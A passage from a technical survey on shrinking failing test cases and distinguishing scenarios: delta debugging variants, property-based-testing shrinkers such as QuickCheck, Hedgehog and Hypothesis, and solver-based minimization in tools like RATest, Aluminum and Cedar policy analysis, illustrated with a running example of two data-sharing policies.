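Hierarchical delta debugging (HDD) tries to avoid the invalid candidates that slowed the GCC run. It parses the input into a tree and applies ddmin to one level at a time, so it deletes whole functions or statements instead of characters. Perses uses the input language's grammar for the same purpose. Tao and Xue say that both aim for syntactically valid candidates but often produce ones that are invalid in other ways, such as a program that uses an undefined variable.

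*Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) describes two further approaches. GReduce works on inputs produced by a generator, and applies ddmin to the steps the generator took. The paper's own method uses a language model to write a reducer for each input format, because adapting one by hand takes time and expertise.

The running example is a flat list of facts, which has no grammar, so none of this helps there. It could help when a scenario is a nested record, such as one with a recipient who has a nationality and an employer. A reducer could then remove the recipient and everything about them in one step.

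### Probabilistic delta debugging

ProbDD estimates the probability that each element is necessary. All elements start with the same probability *p*, and ProbDD chooses the number of elements *s* to delete that maximizes the expected gain, s(1 − p)ˢ. With p = 0.25, it tries to delete four at a time. If the deletion fails, it raises the probability for those four to about 0.37, and once this has happened to all the remaining elements, it tries two at a time. If it tries to delete a single element and fails, that element gets probability 1 and stays.

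In *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, Zhang and colleagues use an eight-line Python program to show that ddmin and ProbDD can reach 1-minimal results of very different sizes, depending on which lines they delete first. Line 5 sets a variable to 3, line 7 overwrites it with the result of a calculation, and line 8 crashes. Because of line 7, ddmin can delete line 5, but then the calculation needs every other line, so ddmin stops at seven lines after testing 30 candidates. In the run they show, ProbDD deletes the calculation instead and reaches two lines, line 5 and the crash, after eight candidates. ProbDD picks at random among equally likely elements, so another run might do worse.

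They also find that the probabilities are unnecessary. Each round multiplies them by about 1.58 regardless of the test results, so they serve only to count rounds. Their simplified version, CDD, calculates the size of the parts from the round number. The table compares the three algorithms on 76 benchmarks, using geometric means. Sizes are in tokens (the words and symbols of a program), and each algorithm's column gives the final size, the time in seconds and the number of tests.

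| Benchmarks | Original size | ddmin | ProbDD | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 C programs that trigger compiler bugs | 64,599 | 777 tokens, 10,486 s, 34,013 tests | 775 tokens, 5,828 s, 11,652 tests | 760 tokens, 5,676 s, 11,512 tests |
| 10 command-line utilities | 65,151 | 15,080 tokens, 43,827 s, 72,140 tests | 15,152 tokens, 28,505 s, 11,803 tests | 15,235 tokens, 21,782 s, 10,686 tests |
| 46 XML files that trigger bugs in a database | 20,190 | 56 tokens, 972 s, 453 tests | 56 tokens, 819 s, 314 tests | 58 tokens, 821 s, 327 tests |

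Overall, ProbDD took 27% less time than ddmin and ran 52% fewer tests, with no significant difference in final size. It ran fewer tests mainly because it skipped two kinds that rarely pass. On the C programs, ddmin ran 490,896 tests that kept a small part and deleted everything else, and nine of them passed. It ran another 170,884 that retried earlier deletions, and 222 of those passed.

These success rates may not carry over to specifications. A fragment of a C program seldom compiles, but a few facts usually make a scenario to which both specifications can be applied. In the running example, "urgent" passes on its own. Even on the XML files, about 6% of the tests that kept only a small part passed. Retries almost never passed, but they may succeed more often when rules have exceptions, as when "confirmed" can be removed only after "urgent".

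Tao and Xue's method, PMA, reduces the number of tests in another way, by estimating how close the test is to monotone. If a test is monotone, a reducer can skip every candidate contained in a failed one. Doing so in the trace above would cut the 13 tests to 7 without changing the result. PMA counts how often earlier tests were consistent with monotonicity and how often they violated it, and uses the balance to set the probability of skipping a candidate. It took 59.2% less time than CHISEL, a reducer that uses reinforcement learning to choose candidates, and produced programs that were 6.7% smaller. Compared with ProbDD, it took 22.0% less time and produced programs that were 3.0% smaller.

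### When each step unlocks the next

All these reducers search locally, moving from one candidate that still fails to a slightly smaller one. MacIver, in *A pathological example for test-case reduction*, shows how long this can take. His test fails whenever two whole numbers differ by at most one. The reducer can lower either number but not both at once, so to preserve the failure it has to lower them in turn, by at most two each time. Starting from *m* and *n*, it needs at least (m + n)/2 tests. For two numbers near a million, that is about a million tests, although the numbers take only a few characters to write.

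A scenario made only of true-or-false facts cannot cause such a long search, because each successful step removes at least one fact, so there are at most *n* such steps. But real rules often compare amounts and dates. Suppose one payment policy matches a payment to its invoice if the amounts differ by no more than a cent, and another policy never does. A reducer that lowers one amount at a time would go through MacIver's sequence.

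MacIver's library Hypothesis limits the number of successful reductions, so the user gets a partly reduced case instead of a long wait. A patch that lowers both numbers together would fix this example, but he argues that someone could construct another example that defeats it. He suspects the problem seldom comes up because testing tools favour small values and rarely find bugs that depend on such coincidences. If so, the absence of slow reductions could mean the tools are missing whole classes of bugs.

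### What the benchmarks measure

Zhang and colleagues compare reducers by final size, running time and number of tests. Tao and Xue also report size and time, plus tokens deleted per second. A reducer can do well on all these measures and still remove the cause of the original disagreement from the scenario.

CDD does this on the eight facts if it starts with parts of four facts each, as in its authors' worked example. It first deletes the first four facts together, which causes the slippage described earlier, and it ends with "urgent" alone after six tests, one of them on the empty scenario. On the same facts in the same order, ddmin took 13 tests and kept three facts. CDD is clearly better on size and number of tests, but its result no longer shows the disagreement about encryption.

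Test cases that trigger the same bug may still look different after reduction. The 46 XML files trigger eight different bugs, and nine of the files are listed under the same one. After ddmin, the smallest of these nine has 38 tokens and the largest 156. Recognising duplicates by their reduced form would be hard here, although every file ended up at less than 1% of its original size.

Regehr, in *Generalizing and Criticizing Delta Debugging*, writes that debugging is "generally pretty easy" when the input is small and highly relevant. But the smallest input is not always the easiest to debug. *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes a crash for which ordinary reduction left a log of 40,000 lines. When the test also rejected any candidate with a longer log, the reduced input was slightly larger, but its log was 10,100 lines and the programmer found the bug within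 half an hour.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies systems in which the same input fails only some of the time. Besides size and speed, it measures how often a reduced input still triggers the original failure. In every case, the reduced inputs did so more often than the original ones. This is good evidence that reduction preserved the failure, though a reduced input can trigger the same failure for a different reason.

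*Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) notes that ddmin finds a minimal input but does not locate the faulty statement when a program runs normally and gives a wrong result. Its tool, DDMIN-LOC, uses both the failing and non-failing candidates that ddmin tries along the way. It ranks the program's statements by how closely running them is associated with failure. DDMIN-LOC needs only one failing input to start, but so far it works only for programs that take text as input. The ranking can also suffer when ddmin produces many more candidates of one kind than of the other.

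The rejected candidates could be useful for specifications too. In the trace of the eight facts, both rule sets forbid sending in test 2, where the only facts are external and personal data, but they disagree in test 11, where the file is also encrypted. So ddmin has already found the near miss that dd searches for, but it returns only the minimal case.

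## Property-based-testing shrinkers and how they compare

Delta debugging shrinks a scenario that someone has already found, while property-based testing both finds and shrinks one. The user writes a *property*, a statement that should hold for every input, and a *generator*, which produces random inputs. The tool checks the property on these inputs until one fails, and then a *shrinker*, the field's name for a reducer, simplifies the failing input.

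To compare two specifications, the user makes their agreement the property. For the running example, it could look like this:

```
generate a scenario:
    facts = {}
    for each name in: external, personal data, encrypted,
                      confirmed, urgent, weekday, large file
        if coin() = 1, add name to facts
    if external is in facts and coin() = 1, add signed agreement
    return facts

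property: for every generated scenario s, A(s) = B(s)
```

The generator allows a signed agreement only for external recipients, because colleagues do not sign one. A and B disagree on about 28% of the scenarios it produces, so a failure soon turns up. Two-thirds of these failures concern urgent requests rather than encryption.

This property fails whenever A and B disagree on s, whichever one forbids it. To test for one direction of disagreement, the user can instead write "whenever A forbids s, B forbids s", which fails only when A forbids s and B permits it.

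### QuickCheck: a shrink function for each data type

QuickCheck, the Haskell library that popularised property-based testing, shrinks a value using a function that returns a list of simpler ones. It supplies such functions for basic types like numbers and lists, and users write or derive them for their own types. For a set of facts, the function could return every version of the set with one fact removed.

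QuickCheck tests these candidates in order, moves to the first one that still fails the property, and applies the shrink function to it. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) explains that QuickCheck never goes back to the candidates it skipped, so the order of the list affects which counterexample it ends with.

QuickCheck removes the same five of the eight facts as the earlier single-deletion passes, but it restarts from the top of the list after each success. It takes 24 tests to get down to the three facts about encryption, compared with 13 for ddmin.

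Five of the 24 candidates have a signed agreement but no external recipient, a combination the generator would never produce. They do no harm here because A and B agree on them. But suppose B had a third rule that forbids sending a large file to anyone with a signed agreement. A would then permit a scenario with the facts "external", "large file" and "signed agreement", and B would forbid it. QuickCheck would remove "external" because the two still disagree without it, and the final case would be a colleague with a signed agreement. A policy owner might dismiss that case as impossible, although the disagreement is real for external recipients.

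The user can prevent this by repeating the generator's condition in the shrink function or in the property. Hypothesis' *Integrated vs type based shrinking* criticises QuickCheck for shrinking values according to their type, regardless of how the generator produced them.

### Hedgehog: simpler values inside the generator

Hedgehog, another Haskell library, uses integrated shrinking, in which the generator also determines how its values shrink. Each run of the generator produces a tree with the generated scenario at the top and simpler versions below it. To shrink a failure, Hedgehog moves down the tree as long as the property keeps failing. In the running example, the simpler versions without "external" also have no signed agreement, because the same generator produced them.

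The user no longer writes a separate shrink function, but the results depend on how the generator is built. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) says that this approach reduces poorly when one part of a generator depends on another's result, as the signed agreement depends on "external". *Compositional Generator Equivalence (Extended Version)* (Vandikas, Sotoudeh and Chechik, 2026) shows that even adding a step that does nothing can change the trees a larger generator produces. Two generators that produce the same scenarios equally often may therefore lead to different minimal cases.

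### Hypothesis: shrinking the random choices

The Python library Hypothesis shrinks the random choices behind a scenario instead of the scenario itself, a method MacIver and Donaldson call internal reduction. The generator's only randomness comes from coin flips, so the list of their results, the *choice sequence*, is enough to recreate the scenario. The eight-fact scenario comes from the sequence 11111111. Hypothesis changes the sequence, runs the generator on the changed version and tests the resulting scenario.

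The table compares one shrink step in QuickCheck and Hypothesis, an attempt to remove "external" from the eight facts.

| | QuickCheck | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | removes "external" from the set | changes the first choice from 1 to 0 |
| New scenario | the other seven facts | the other facts, without "signed agreement" |
| Could the generator produce it? | no | yes |
| Verdicts | both permit | both permit |
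| Result | rejected | rejected |

In the Hypothesis column, the recipient is not external, so the generator makes no choice about an agreement and uses only seven choices. A later attempt that changes the fifth choice to 0 removes "urgent" and succeeds.

With B's third rule added, the scenario with "external", "large file" and "signed agreement" has the choice sequence 10000011. Changing the first choice to 0 removes both "external" and "signed agreement". A and B then agree, so Hypothesis rejects the change and the final case keeps its external recipient.

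MacIver and Donaldson illustrate the method with a program that crashes on unbalanced trees. In three steps, the reducer cuts a sequence of 25 choices to seven. It replaces two stretches with shorter runs of zeros, which turns whole branches into single leaves, and then swaps two choices. The reducer needs no tree-specific logic, but it records which choices each part of the generator used, because otherwise it would have far too many stretches to try.

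The 2020 version of Hypothesis stored choices as bits, and a sequence was normally invalid only if it was too short. Hypothesis now stores typed choices, such as whole numbers or strings. DeVoe (2025), in *How can I specify choice sequences to run for a test?*, confirms that an altered sequence may contain a string where the generator expects a number, and says that the shrinker works around this in practice. Other libraries have adopted the approach, including hegeltest, a Rust library whose shrinker is a port of the one in Hypothesis.

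### What counts as simpler

Hypothesis prefers shorter choice sequences and, between two of the same length, the one with the smaller value at the first place where they differ. In this order, called *shortlex*, 0111111 comes before 10000000, which comes before 11000000.

Short sequences are preferred on the assumption that every part of a test case takes some choices to produce. MacIver and Donaldson measured a correlation of 0.73 between sequence length and program size for randomly generated C programs. The second rule is necessary because generators usually use a fixed number of bits for a whole number, so 5 and 500 take equally long sequences. Comparing values from left to right moves such numbers towards zero.

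The order does not always match what a reader would call simple. A developer points out on GitHub that 999 random bytes count as smaller than 1,000 zero bytes. In the running example, 0111111 has six facts and 10000000 has only one, but Hypothesis ranks the first as smaller because it is shorter.

The same preference makes slippage more likely. "Urgent" alone has the sequence 0000100 and the three facts about encryption have 11100000, so moving from encryption to "urgent" counts as an improvement under the bare property. The pinned property would rule that move out.

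The order also settles ties. In the earlier example of a login with twenty warning signs, any ten signs made an equally small case. If the generator draws a zero or one for each sign in turn, the first sequence in shortlex order is ten zeros followed by ten ones, so the preferred case always shows the last ten signs. MacIver favours a complete order like this because it gives every test a single best answer, which helps in recognising duplicates, whereas QuickCheck defines no order. The drawback of a complete order is that a reader who sees the same ten signs in every report has even more reason to think that only those ten matter.

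Hypothesis encodes decimal numbers so that nonzero values shrink towards 1.0, to make the results easier to read. In the computer's standard format, they would shrink towards 5e-324, which itself looks like a fault. Hypothesis represents 9.0 as 9 but 9.1 as 9237896145653045656, so it treats 9.0 as much simpler. A policy owner is therefore more likely to see a round amount, unless the disagreement depends on a threshold.

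Vandikas and colleagues object that the right notion of "simpler" depends on the application and that Hypothesis gives users no direct control over it. They add that its built-in heuristics are unpredictable and can change with an update. Version 6.165.2, for example, extended a method that lets a value from a narrow generator shrink as if a wider one had produced it. Users still have some indirect control through the generator. If 0 stood for an encrypted file instead of an unencrypted one, shrinking would favour encrypted files.

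### The 2020 evaluation

MacIver and Donaldson compared Hypothesis with two reducers that edit the text of a test case directly. C-Reduce specialises in C programs, and Picire is a modern implementation of delta debugging. They ran each reducer on 200 C programs and 200 Python programs.

Many of these cases involve disagreements between two programs. Some of the C programs gave different output when built with different compilers. Each Python program passed a style checker after the formatter black processed it, but the formatter yapf then introduced a style error. The table gives the average final size in bytes, measured after automatic formatting, and the average number of tests.

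| | C programs: size | C programs: tests | Python programs: size | Python programs: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reduction | 1,964 | | 417 | |
| C-Reduce | 120 | 3,968 | 71 | 863 |
| Picire | 345 | 3,139 | 76 | 529 |
| Hypothesis | 812 | 762 | 72 | 1,285 |

On the Python programs, the three reducers produced results of about the same size. On the C programs, Hypothesis's results were much larger, but about half of their text was unavoidable because Csmith, the generator, puts the same standard code in every program and cannot produce one smaller than 410 bytes. After subtracting each tool's unavoidable minimum, the averages are about 402 bytes for Hypothesis and 331 for Picire.

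Csmith produces only programs whose behaviour the C language defines, and regeneration preserves this guarantee. For C-Reduce and Picire, MacIver and Donaldson had to add a validity check that looked for compiler warnings and ran the program under an error detector. Even so, one C-Reduce result called a print function with too many arguments, which is legal in C but which they thought likely to distract someone debugging the program. The corresponding Hypothesis result was more than twice as long but had no such oddity.

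Hypothesis needed the fewest tests on the C programs, but it ran the generator almost three times for every test. Csmith was slow to start, so Hypothesis took longer overall than Picire. The experiment also covered only small inputs, because Hypothesis limits choice sequences to 8 KB and only about 2% of the bug-triggering sequences for Csmith were that short.

In another experiment, MacIver and Donaldson reduced 2,930 sequences of operations that caused errors in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Hypothesis ran about 20 times as many tests as a version of delta debugging adapted to the task, and its results were 17% smaller. They call this "relatively expensive for a marginal gain".

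They also compared Hypothesis with QuickCheck and SmartCheck, a generic reducer for Haskell data, on five small benchmarks. On one benchmark, whose author had designed it to be hard for QuickCheck, Hypothesis reached an average size of 2.1 in 95 tests, and QuickCheck reached 11.3 in 1,439. On the other four, the sizes were similar, but Hypothesis needed about two to four times as many tests. One benchmark had to be corrected first, because much of SmartCheck's good performance on it came from small but invalid cases.

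MacIver and Donaldson present convenience and validity as the main benefits of internal reduction, and claim only that its results are good enough to be useful. Their evidence supports this, but it does not show that the results are easier to understand, because they measured bytes and tests rather than how well people debugged.

### Comparisons from 2026

Keles and colleagues compared QuickCheck, Hedgehog and Falsify, a Haskell library that shrinks a tree of random numbers and reruns the generator. They used four small programs with planted bugs: two kinds of search tree and two simple programming languages. They searched exhaustively for the smallest failing input and counted the edits between it and each tool's result. The search succeeded for all but 24 of the 167 bug-and-property pairs.

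With generators that produce only valid inputs, QuickCheck came closest to the smallest input on both kinds of tree and on one of the languages. On that language, its results were typically more than 50 edits closer than the other two tools' results. Falsify produced the smallest results on the other language. QuickCheck was also usually the fastest at shrinking.

Hedgehog wasted fewer tests on invalid candidates than QuickCheck, as one would expect from a tool that regenerates its inputs. Between 26% and 56% of its candidates still failed the property, compared with 5–12% of QuickCheck's. But Falsify also regenerates its inputs, and only 2–3% of its candidates still failed. Hedgehog's advantage did not make it faster or its results consistently better.

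When the generators could produce invalid inputs and the tools discarded them, shrinking made much less difference. Large random inputs are rarely valid, so the first failure was usually small already. Shrinking typically brought it only three to nine edits closer to the smallest input, compared with 18 to 98 for generators that produce only valid inputs.

The comparison may favour QuickCheck, since the generators were adapted from ones written for it. The test programs also ran so quickly that the tools took up most of the time. Keles and colleagues did not test Hypothesis. They describe debugging time as the ultimate measure of a shrinker, which would require a user study to measure.

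*Programmable Property-Based Testing* (Keles, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme difference. On programs in a small typed language, a simple shrinker working on the data type made failing inputs 2.66 times smaller on average. The integrated shrinker of RackCheck, a library for the Racket language, made them only 1.04 times smaller. In 360 trials, it produced a smaller input 66 times and a larger one 68 times. It measures size by the generator's choices, and simpler choices did not always lead to smaller programs.

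For a flat list of facts like the running example, these results favour deletion by type with a validity check. The check is one line of code, and every deletion leaves a case with fewer facts. Regeneration is more useful when facts depend on one another in many ways and a separate validity check would be hard to write.

### Cedar: a formal model against the production code

The policy language Cedar provides a working example of two specifications compared by random testing. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the program that decides whether to allow a request. One is a short, readable model in Lean, a language for writing proofs, and the other is the production code in Rust. A generator produces policies, data and requests, and both versions process them. If their outputs differ, one of them has a bug. The tests run daily for six hours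 per property, and most properties get millions of inputs.

The team found 21 bugs by random testing. Ten were disagreements between the model and the production code, and the others violated separate properties, for example that printing a policy and reading it back should leave it unchanged. In one case, the model was wrong because it rejected a valid way of writing an internet address.

Another disagreement led the team to change the language. Cedar could originally report the size of a string, but the two versions counted it differently. Possible units included bytes and characters, and "é" is one character but two bytes in a common encoding. The team removed the feature because they decided it would confuse users more than it helped them.

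The generator first creates a schema, which lists the allowed kinds of data, and then creates data, policies and requests to match. If it created policies and data independently, most policies would refer to things that did not exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. Even with the schema, 35.5% of the policy conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". Adding another generator for conditions reduced this share to 9.7%.

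These restrictions also hid some bugs. The generators produced only correctly written policies, so they missed crashes on malformed ones. They also missed an error in the production code's group-membership test, because they never produced an input that triggered it. Regeneration likewise cannot reach a disagreement on a scenario that its generator never produces.

Random testing compares the two versions of Cedar's decision program. Disselkoen and colleagues describe a different method for comparing two sets of policies. A tool translates both sets into logical formulas, and a solver then searches for a request that one set allows and the other does not. If no such request exists, the solver can prove it, which random testing cannot do.

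## Solver-based minimization and its measured results

Delta debugging and property-based shrinkers get information about two specifications only by running them on candidate scenarios. When the specifications' rules are available, a program can translate them into one logical formula that describes every scenario on which the specifications differ. A *solver*, which searches for values that make a formula true, can then find the smallest such scenario without testing scenarios one at a time.

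The translation uses one Boolean variable per fact, which is true if the fact is in the scenario. For the running example, with the direction pinned to "A forbids and B permits", the solver's input amounts to this:

```
constraints:
    external and personal data
    not (external and personal data and not encrypted)
    not (urgent and not confirmed)

minimize:
    external + personal data + encrypted + confirmed
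    + urgent + weekday + large file + signed agreement
```

The first constraint makes A forbid the sending. The other two keep both of B's rules from applying, so B permits it. The objective is the number of true variables, which equals the number of facts in the scenario.

Since the first constraint requires an external recipient and personal data, the second can hold only if the file is encrypted. The constraints therefore simplify to:

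external ∧ personal data ∧ encrypted ∧ (¬urgent ∨ confirmed)

Every scenario that satisfies this formula contains the first three facts. Those three are enough to satisfy it, because "urgent" is then false and the last condition holds. The optimum is therefore the three-fact case about encryption. If the direction were not pinned, the optimum would be "urgent" alone.

The formula is more informative than its smallest solution. It covers all 24 scenarios that A forbids and B permits, and its last condition shows that an urgent, unconfirmed request would end the disagreement. The three-fact case meets that condition only because missing facts count as false, so a policy owner who sees only the case would not learn about the condition.

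Keeping scenarios valid requires one more constraint. If only external recipients can have a signed agreement, the formula can include "signed agreement implies external", so the solver never returns a scenario in which a colleague has one. The formula can also set every fact outside a known scenario to false, which limits the search to that scenario's facts.

### Asking for the fewest facts

An ordinary satisfiability (SAT) solver returns any values that make a formula true, however many facts they include. *Min-ones satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether the formula can be true with at most *k* true variables. In the running example, this is impossible for *k* = 2 and possible for *k* = 3, so three is the smallest number of true variables.

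MaxSAT can express the same problem using hard constraints, which must hold, and soft constraints, of which the solver satisfies as many as it can. Here the hard constraints require the verdicts to differ as required by the problem, and each fact has a soft constraint that it be false. Five of the eight soft constraints can hold. Soft constraints can also have weights, so a user who finds some facts harder to interpret than others can give those facts' constraints higher weights, which makes the solver favor removing them.

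Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends the formulas to numbers, text and other kinds of data, so they can express rules such as a $500 refund limit. An *optimizing* SMT solver also accepts an objective, like the sum above.

Unlike deletion, all of these methods can find a smallest scenario. The problem is NP-hard in general, so some formulas will take a solver far too long.

### RATest and the registration queries

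RATest, which Miao and colleagues built for their database course, uses this method on pairs of queries. A scenario is a set of database rows, and each row gets a Boolean variable. RATest obtains its formula from *provenance*, a record of how database rows produced a row in the result. The formula combines variables with "and" when a query joins two rows, "or" when several rows could produce the same result, and "and not" for a difference.

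In the earlier worked example, the instructor wants exactly one computer science course and the student's query accepts one or more. Let *m* stand for Mary's row in the student table, and *c* and *d* for her two computer science registrations. The provenance of Mary's row builds up in stages:

1. The student's query returns Mary if her own row and at least one of the registrations are present, which is m ∧ (c ∨ d).
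2. The instructor's query starts from the same students and removes those with two different computer science courses. Mary is removed if m ∧ c ∧ d.
3. The instructor's query therefore returns her if m ∧ (c ∨ d) ∧ ¬(m ∧ c ∧ d).
4. The queries disagree about her, in the original direction, if the first formula is true and the third is false. This simplifies to m ∧ c ∧ d.

The other eight of the 11 rows do not appear in the final formula, so the solver can set them all to false. The result is Mary and her two courses.

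Jesse's formula requires his own row and any two of his three computer science registrations, but a SAT solver might first return all four rows. RATest's basic algorithm therefore adds a constraint that excludes the solution just found and runs the solver again. It keeps the smallest solution so far and stops when no solutions remain or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. It repeats this process for every row on which the queries disagree. The optimized algorithm picks one such row, computes the provenance of that row alone and gives the formula to an optimizing SMT solver.

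The solver input printed for Mary's example mistakenly omits *m* from the first condition, which reads "c or d". A solver following this formula exactly would return one row instead of three, because a single registration belonging to no student satisfies the condition. RATest's treatment of references between tables would restore the three-row answer by adding the constraint that a registration can stay only if its student does.

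### 170 wrong queries

Miao and colleagues tested RATest on synthetic data, using real queries that 141 students had submitted for an assignment with eight questions. Larger databases exposed more wrong queries, with 111 found using 1,000 rows, 167 using 4,000 rows, and 170 using 100,000 rows. They had to drop two further queries that were too complicated to run.

The table compares the two approaches on the largest database. Both used an optimizing solver here.

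| Disputed rows considered | Mean time | Mean size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| all | 26.29 s | 3.52 rows |
| one | 3.80 s | 3.52 rows |

Considering one disputed row was about seven times as fast as considering all of them and never gave a larger witness. For 168 of the 170 queries, every disputed row had a smallest witness of the same size. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a coincidence, and it may well depend on the kind of error students make. Witnesses of the same size can also reveal different mistakes. If a query contains two mistakes, one disputed row may come from the first and another from the second, so a student who sees one witness will learn about only one of them.

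Most of the time went to steps other than solving, and running the two original queries was usually the slowest. Computing provenance for only one row was 42 times faster than computing it for every row.

The optimizing solver also produced smaller witnesses than repeated calls for arbitrary solutions, even with up to 128 solutions per query. It took hardly any longer than a single such call.

These experiments compare only solver strategies, so they do not measure how much a solver improves on deletion. In the registration example, the solver offers no improvement, because a reducer that deleted one row at a time would also reach three rows.

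### Dan and the bar

The registration example leaves little room for a misleading result. *I-Rex* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to SQL, a widely used query language, and gives an example with more room for one. The instructor asks for drinkers who go only to bars that serve *some* beers they like, but the student's query finds drinkers who go only to bars where they like *every* beer.

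I-Rex keeps five of the 20 rows in the test tables: Dan, his visits to JJ Pub, his liking for Amstel, and the two rows recording that the bar serves Amstel and Dixie. The instructor's query returns Dan because he likes Amstel, but the student's query wrongly omits him because he does not like Dixie.

Two of these rows, the one for Dan and the one for his visits to the bar, also separate the queries on their own. With only these two rows, the bar serves no beer that Dan likes, so the instructor's query omits him. The student's query returns him because there is no beer he dislikes. This case is smaller, but the queries disagree in the opposite direction. I-Rex excludes it by fixing the disputed row and which query returns it.

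Fixing the direction of the disagreement still allows a different five-row case, with Corona in place of Dixie. Dan likes Corona in the full database, but the five rows omit the one recording this, so in the small case he does not. The queries disagree on Dan in the original direction, but for a reason that was false of him in the original data. Both cases have five rows, so minimizing the number of rows does not favour the one with Dixie.

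### Why totals and averages resist shrinking

When a rule depends on a total, an average or a count, a small case may be impossible. Suppose an instructor asks for each student's average grade in computer science, but a submitted query averages all courses. Mary has grades of 100 and 75 in computer science and 95 in economics, so the correct average is 87.5 and the submitted query returns 90. To preserve the result "Mary, 90", a reducer has to keep her own row and all three registrations, because removing any grade changes the average.

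Miao and colleagues therefore drop the requirement to keep the original value and require only that the two queries give different results for the group. Two rows, Mary and her economics course, are then enough. The correct query returns nothing for her, and the student's query returns 95. Originally the queries returned different averages, and now only one returns an average, but the same mistake still causes the disagreement.

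The formula for a total or average contains a term for every row in the group, so it can become very large. Miao and colleagues also tried a shortcut that ignores the total or average and looks for a row that only one of the queries would count in it, such as the economics course. The shortcut then checks that the full queries give different results, because different sets of grades can have the same average. If the results match, the solver has to find another solution.

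The experiment tested both methods on queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, using two wrong versions of each query that the researchers made themselves. The table gives the solver's running time in seconds.

| Query | Full formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 | no result after 2 hours | 0.0151 |
| Q16 | 0.2471 | 0.0022 |
| Q18 | 0.0134 | 0.0039 |
| Q21 | 31.1106 | 0.0066 |
| Q21 with an added condition on a total | 155.6828 | 0.0061 |

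The shortcut applies when both queries do the same final calculation on different rows. It would not help with two policies that use the same transactions but compare the total with different limits.

### Changing the constant as well

A threshold in the queries can also force a counterexample to be large. Suppose both queries return only students with at least three courses, but the student's query again omits the restriction to computer science. It returns Mary, who has two computer science courses and one in economics. Any counterexample must contain a student and at least three registrations, because otherwise both queries return nothing. With a threshold of 50, it would need at least 50 registrations.

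RATest also lets the solver change the threshold. It replaces the constant in both queries with a variable, then looks for a value and the smallest set of rows that together make the queries differ. With the threshold lowered from three to one, Mary and her economics course are enough to show a difference. On TPC-H's Q18, this reduced the average counterexample from 25.3 rows to 7.5, while the solver's time rose only from 0.0134 to 0.0210 seconds.

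The altered queries return different results on the smaller case, but the original queries may not. For example, with the threshold at three, both original queries return nothing on the two rows for Mary and her economics course.

The same would happen with policies. Suppose one rule set blocks a login after ten warning signs, and another also blocks after ten but counts only signs from the past hour. The smallest scenario that distinguishes them has ten signs, one of them older than an hour. If both thresholds drop to one, a single old sign is enough to isolate the difference in what the rules count. But the deployed rule sets both permit that login, so a policy owner who tries the case on them will see no disagreement and may dismiss the report as mistaken unless it states the changed threshold. The altered case may explain the difference better than the ten-sign case, but it cannot serve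 as a regression test for the original rules.

### Minimal models with an ordinary solver

A solver that cannot optimize can still find a minimal scenario. One method starts from any solution and adds two constraints: every fact that is false in it must stay false, and at least one fact that is true must become false. Any new solution is then a proper subset of the old one. The method repeats this until no solution exists, which proves that no proper subset of the current scenario distinguishes the specifications.

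Starting from the pinned formula and all eight facts, this method takes at most six solver calls, since each of the first five removes at least one fact and the last one fails. Each call searches all proper subsets at once, so the method does not stop at three facts on the earlier example of an invoice charged to two budgets.

*Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool for exploring specifications through minimal scenarios. The tool, also called Aluminum, modifies Alloy, a widely used program that finds scenarios satisfying a specification. Alloy's scenarios can contain facts that the specification does not require, while Aluminum presents only minimal ones. It runs on existing SAT solvers, and Nelson and colleagues describe the extra computation as small.

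Aluminum also lets the user add facts to a minimal scenario, backtrack, and find out which additions are consistent with the specification. This could recover some of what minimization hides. In the running example, a user who adds "urgent" to the three facts about encryption would also have to add "confirmed", because otherwise B forbids the sending and the two specifications agree. The larger scenario shows B's second rule, which the three-fact scenario does not.

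The model finder described in *Razor*, for which Aluminum was a preliminary step, compares scenarios for minimality by *homomorphism* rather than by which has fewer facts. A homomorphism maps the people and objects of one scenario to those of another so that every fact that holds in the first also holds in the second. The scenario that maps to the other counts as less noisy.

Razor's ordering avoids unnecessary coincidences. A scenario in which one person assigns a grade and another receives it maps to a scenario in which the same person does both, but there is no map in the other direction. The ordering therefore prefers the two-person scenario, while an objective that minimizes the number of people would prefer the one-person scenario. The student in Fisler and colleagues' policy comparison fills both roles. If the disagreement does not depend on one person having both roles, a scenario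 with two people would probably be more useful to a reader.

### Comparing Cedar policies

Amazon's AI agent platform applies rules to tool requests, and these rules are written in Cedar, a language designed so that solvers could analyse it. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a toolkit that reports whether a new set of policies is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each set allows some requests that the other denies.

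These results show which specification permits something that the other forbids. If A and B from the running example were written in Cedar, with a rule that permits everything they do not forbid, they would be incomparable, since each forbids something that the other permits.

AWS's example is a photo-sharing application. In the original policy, owners can view their own photos and anyone can view image files that are not private. A developer splits this policy into three rules, which permit access by owners, permit access to image files, and forbid access to anything private. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because the third rule also blocks owners from viewing their own private photos. After the developer removes the third rule and adds the privacy condition to the second rule as an "unless" clause, the tool reports that the sets are equivalent.

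A minimal distinguishing scenario for the first attempt has two facts: the user owns the photo, and the photo is private. The output in the example lists the type of user, the action, the type of resource and the status "Less Permissive", but no scenario, so the developer has to work out which photos are affected. This is easy with three short rules but would be harder with fifty.

Cedar's command-line client can supply the missing request. Its "equivalent" command looks for any request on which two policy sets differ, and its "implies" command looks for one that the first set allows and the second denies. Both print a counterexample by default. The user can turn the counterexample off or ask for more detail, but there is no option for a smaller one.

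### From a solver's answer to a request

A solver's answer must be converted into a request that someone could make. *SymCert* (2026) explains the conversion using an online learning platform whose policy lets any user take a level-100 course in the category "CS". When an analysis checks whether the policy denies everything, the solver finds a counterexample, a course called "Lean 101".

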